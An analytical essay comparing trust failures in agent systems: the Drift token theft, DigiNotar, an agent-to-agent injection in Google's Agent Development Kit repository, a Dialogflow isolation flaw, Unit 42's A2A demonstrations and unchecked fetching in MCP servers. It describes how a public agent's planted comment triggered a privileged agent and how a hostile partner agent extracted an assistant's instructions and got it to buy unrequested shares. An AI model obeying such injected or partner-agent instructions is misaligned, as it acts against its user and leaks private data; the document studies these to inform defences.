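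### The stolen Drift tokens

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies also connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, which Drift's systems held. Salesforce accepted requests that came with a company's token because that company had approved Drift.

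The dates below are all in 2025 and come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat researchers, and from notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins |
| March to June | The attackers use Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, and download some of its code |
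| 8 to 18 August | They export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's tokens |
| 28 August | Google warns that tokens for every service connected to Drift may be compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

The attackers moved from the GitHub account to Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens there. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, said a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to tokens for any organisation linked to Drift. They then used those tokens to export the data directly. None of the published accounts involves deceiving Drift's language model.

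Estimates of the damage vary widely. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had publicly confirmed an impact, a narrower measure than Google's.

The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys, so the harm could reach systems that had no connection to Drift. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Anatomy of a SaaS Supply Chain Cascade*, a hacker group found cloud credentials for the outsourcing company TELUS Digital in stolen data, and the company suffered the worst of the later breaches. In August, Google's incident responders told CyberScoop that they had seen no further use of the stolen credentials.

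Google said the thefts stopped once Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens, 12 days after the exports began. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves, and Salesloft could only advise them to cancel those keys. Before bringing Drift back, Salesloft replaced its credentials, improved its logging and reduced privileges inside its own systems.

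### DigiNotar and the loss of an issuer

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers around the world accepted as a trust anchor. The Dutch government used its certificates for public services. In 2011 an intruder gained the power to issue certificates in its name.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the DigiNotar breach for the security company Fox-IT. DigiNotar kept its certificate-issuing servers in a highly secured room, on a part of its network with no direct access from the internet. The intruder broke into its public web servers on 17 June, reached the protected servers through other machines on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about. By the end of the month it thought it had contained the problem.

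DigiNotar had missed a certificate covering Google's sites. Attackers had used it for weeks to pose as Google before someone posted it publicly on 28 August. Browsers from 298,140 internet addresses had asked DigiNotar whether the certificate was valid, and 95% of those addresses were in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat the number of addresses as a very rough estimate of the number of victims, because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

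DigiNotar could not recover by cancelling only the false certificates. The investigators identified 531 of them, but the intruder had controlled all eight issuing servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar stored on the same machines. Some servers also held serial numbers that did not match any official record. The intruder could have issued false certificates that looked almost identical to genuine ones, so nobody could tell which of DigiNotar's certificates were safe.

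Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and others therefore stopped accepting any DigiNotar certificates (IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*). Customers who had done nothing wrong lost working certificates. The company went bankrupt, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised it in *Operation Black Tulip* for not immediately telling customers or the authorities about the attack.

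Drift could cancel its customers' tokens and issue new ones, but an issuer can't do the same with certificates if it can't tell its own from an intruder's.

### A public agent with a trusted account

Google's Agent Development Kit is a set of tools for building agents, and Google used agents to help run the kit's public code repository. One agent read changes that the public had proposed, labelled them and wrote comments. A more privileged agent took instructions from comments, but only those written by trusted contributors.

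Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, a report for Pillar Security, found that the public agent posted from an account with a trusted contributor's status. Text in a stranger's proposal could therefore lead the public agent to write a comment that triggered the privileged agent. The account check correctly confirmed that the comment came from the trusted account, but a stranger had decided what it contained.

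Pillar Security describes this as the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The weak configuration was Google's, and another researcher had already made the live public agent repeat planted text. But Lisichkin tested the link between the two agents in a copy of the set-up, so "production" describes the configuration more accurately than the test.

An attacker could have used the privileged agent's token to edit other people's comments and make a malicious change look reviewed and approved. A human maintainer still had to add the change to the code, so Google declined to pay a reward, though it credited Lisichkin and strengthened the repository's protections.

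Within days of the discovery, Google added an agent that wrote fixes for reported problems, and a public agent could trigger it in the same way. This exposed a long-lived token for the trusted account and a key to a Google Cloud project. Google judged the impact to be limited because code had to go through a separate internal import and review, but it confirmed that the key gave access to several services, including its AI platform Vertex AI. Lisichkin could not tell from outside how much access the account's token gave. Google removed the affected automation and confirmed the fix on 21 July.

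### One edit permission, many agents

Dialogflow CX is Google's platform for building customer-service agents. Developers can add their own code to an agent, and Google runs that code on its servers. The security company Varonis reported in *Rogue Agent* (2026) that all of a customer's agents with such code in the same project shared one running environment. Someone with permission to edit a single agent could alter that environment and so affect the others.

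The attacker could read live conversations and make an agent send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password. Users would have trusted those messages because they came from the company's genuine agent. The company trusted Google to keep the agents apart and had no way to inspect the environment. It might have given an employee the edit permission without realising that it allowed them to run code alongside every other agent.

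Varonis says the attack could reach every agent in the project, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that only agents with custom code were exposed. It says the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account, and that a stranger on the internet could not have carried out the attack.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a partial fix in April 2026 and completed it in June. Google said in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that it knew of no compromised customers and that customers did not need to do anything, but Varonis recommends that they check their records for suspicious edits. The edit that started an attack would have left a trace, but customers' logs did not record changes to the shared environment, so a customer that found nothing suspicious couldn't rule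 out an attack.

### A hostile partner in an open session

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published two demonstrations of attacks that, unlike the Drift and Dialogflow cases, depended on fooling a model. In both, a financial assistant used A2A to ask a separate, hostile research assistant for market news.

The research assistant exploited the back-and-forth that A2A allows during a task. In one demonstration, its questions led the financial assistant to disclose its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, it persuaded the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not requested. The user still received the news summary, and an ordinary chat window would probably have shown nothing else.

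Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack in real use. The buying demonstration assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had.

Unit 42 recommends signed Agent Cards, but acknowledges that they stop impostors and not a genuine partner agent that someone has taken over. Its main remedy is to have ordinary code pause any sensitive action and ask the user for approval through a channel that the model can't influence. It also suggests comparing each message from the partner with the user's original request and ending the session if the conversation strays from it. This comparison would probably catch an order to buy shares when the user had asked for news more easily than it would catch a question that sounds relevant.

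### Five servers that fetched any address

Agents often ask an MCP server to fetch something, such as a web page or a file. The server may be inside a company's network and able to reach machines that outsiders cannot. If it fetches any address the agent supplies, someone who can influence the agent can use the server to reach those machines. This is called server-side request forgery, and it makes the server a confused deputy.

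The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported this flaw to five organisations, and all of them fixed it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*:

- **Google.** A server that connects agents to databases did not check where its requests would end up. Google's advisory rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and credits Mohiuddin. The fix added lists of permitted and blocked addresses.
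- **JPMorgan Chase.** A server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One accepted only approved domains, and the other fetched anything. Mohiuddin rates this flaw as medium severity.
- **Weaviate.** The database company restricted part of its software to Google's own addresses.
- **The French government.** The flaw was in the official server for the country's open-data platform.
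- **Tangerang.** The Indonesian city's government fixed a flaw of the same type in its MCP server.

Mohiuddin also says that five servers belonging to US federal agencies, including one that handles veterans' claims, have unresolved findings. Most of these details come from Mohiuddin, although Google's advisory independently supports the most serious case. None of the five organisations' servers was malicious, but attackers have built servers that are. The security company CloudSEK describes postmark-mcp, a software package with a hidden back door, as the first confirmed malicious MCP server in real use, in September 2025.

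### A flaw in the protocol or in the code?

In May, Mohiuddin argued that the flaw was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. The five reports fit that prediction. The reasoning is in a June draft submitted to the IETF under the surname Syed, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). The server assumes that an authorised application has checked any address it sends. But a language model chose the address, and text from a stranger may have influenced the choice. According to Syed, the MCP specification has no binding requirement that either side check it.

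In *MCP Security Research*, the researcher felixbillieres reports a similar flaw in MCP's official developer kits, where a hostile server can send a client to any address while the client is working out how to log in. Developers who use those kits can inherit the flaw without making a mistake themselves. Meiri, who leads an AI security team at the network company Akamai, writes that the July 2026 revision of MCP removes some older weaknesses but leaves developers to build critical security boundaries.

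There is also a good case that ordinary carelessness caused these flaws. The security company Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* article describes such flaws as "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". Web developers were making this mistake long before MCP existed, so it would be unsurprising for five unrelated teams to make it even if the protocol had nothing to do with it. JPMorgan's server is the best example, because two tools on it used MCP and only one had the flaw. JPMorgan had also adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. All five organisations fixed their software without any change to MCP.

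Mohiuddin's prediction therefore doesn't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare MCP servers with ordinary web services that do similar jobs. CloudSEK cites a BlueRock Security scan that found the flaw in 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers, but without a comparison group, that figure can't show whether MCP makes the mistake more common.

The mistake seems ordinary, but MCP makes it easier to exploit. Developers know that a web form may contain anything, but a request from their own company's agent looks like internal traffic. It would help if the specification required every developer to treat such requests as untrusted. The fix is the same under either explanation. Syed recommends checking the real destination when the server connects and again after every redirect, and having the operating system block forbidden destinations in case the server's check fails.

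Syed's draft also describes "Protocol Pivoting", in which an injected instruction passes from an MCP tool to another agent over A2A and then to an outside service. This is plausible, but the draft doesn't report it happening in any deployed system. The five fixes confirm only the unchecked fetching.

### Which checks would have helped

| Case | What failed | What would have helped most | What could still have gone wrong |
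|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Authority: stolen tokens worked for the thief | Proof of possession, with keys the intruder couldn't copy | Misuse through Drift's own servers |
| DigiNotar | Vouching: an issuer signed false certificates | Fingerprints in signed DNS records, and a public log | Clients that skip the extra checks |
| Agent Development Kit | Content, then authority | A separate account without trusted status for the public agent | Wrong labels and misleading comments |
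| Dialogflow | Authority: one permission reached other agents | A separate environment for each agent | Misuse of the one agent the attacker could edit |
| A2A session | Content, then authority | Approval outside the model, and no power to trade during a news request | Disclosure of private information |
| MCP servers | Content, then the server's own authority | A check on each destination | Harmful text from a permitted site |

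In the demonstrations, the trusted agent or server was genuine, so better discovery or authentication would have changed little. The two breaches did involve mistaken identity, because Salesforce accepted the thieves as Drift and browsers accepted the attackers as Google.

Short token lifetimes, which the OAuth and workload drafts favour, might not have saved Drift's customers, because Salesloft had to cancel refresh tokens as well as access tokens. Proof of possession would have protected them better, but only if Drift kept the secret keys out of the intruder's reach. A simple check of source addresses could also have interrupted the thefts. Salesloft said genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, yet services accepted the stolen tokens from elsewhere. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss too, since the attackers took support cases that a sales chat agent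 may not have needed.

A client at the Agent Name Service's Bronze tier would have accepted DigiNotar's false certificate for Google, just as browsers did, but a Silver client would have rejected it, provided that DNSSEC protected Google's records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attackers probably redirected users with forged DNS answers, so that protection would have mattered. A public log could have alerted Google to the certificate, which it had never requested, but only if clients refused certificates missing from the log.

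A delegation chain would have helped in the Agent Development Kit case if the privileged agent had required a credential from a human maintainer for each job. The public agent's comment could not then have authorized a job, however convincing it was. A signature on the comment would have helped no more than H's signature on the planted guest review.

None of the discovery or delegation standards would have fixed the Dialogflow vulnerability, because it was in the underlying infrastructure. AgentKernel comes closer to a fix by putting enforcement outside the agent, but a shared enforcement layer has the same problem if one agent can rewrite it. Unit 42 found a related weakness in Vertex AI, where an agent's default permissions let it read all the stored data in a customer's project.

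### Why the cases can't be counted

Researchers look where they have tools and where companies pay rewards, and a stolen token leaves clearer evidence than an injected prompt. This list therefore can't establish that most failures come from excessive authority, or that attackers prefer stolen tokens to prompt injection. Public trackers don't solve this problem. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes the Agent Development Kit demonstration (OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026)), so a count of its entries would mix real harm with harm that researchers only showed to be possible.

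Companies also choose what to reveal. Salesloft at first said, wrongly, that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. When it described the breach in September, it still did not explain how the attackers got into its GitHub account or why the tokens were in its cloud servers, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the intruder could also have copied the keys, so they can't tell whether proof of possession would have worked.

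People who find flaws have an incentive to make them sound serious. Researchers chose the names "Rogue Agent", "agent session smuggling" and "Protocol Pivoting" for their own findings. Palo Alto Networks recommends its own products in the article about session smuggling, and Mohiuddin develops a scanner for MCP servers. The flaws may still be serious, and Google fixed those in its products. But the conditions an attack requires, such as an insider's permission or a maintainer's approval, are a better guide to its danger than its name.
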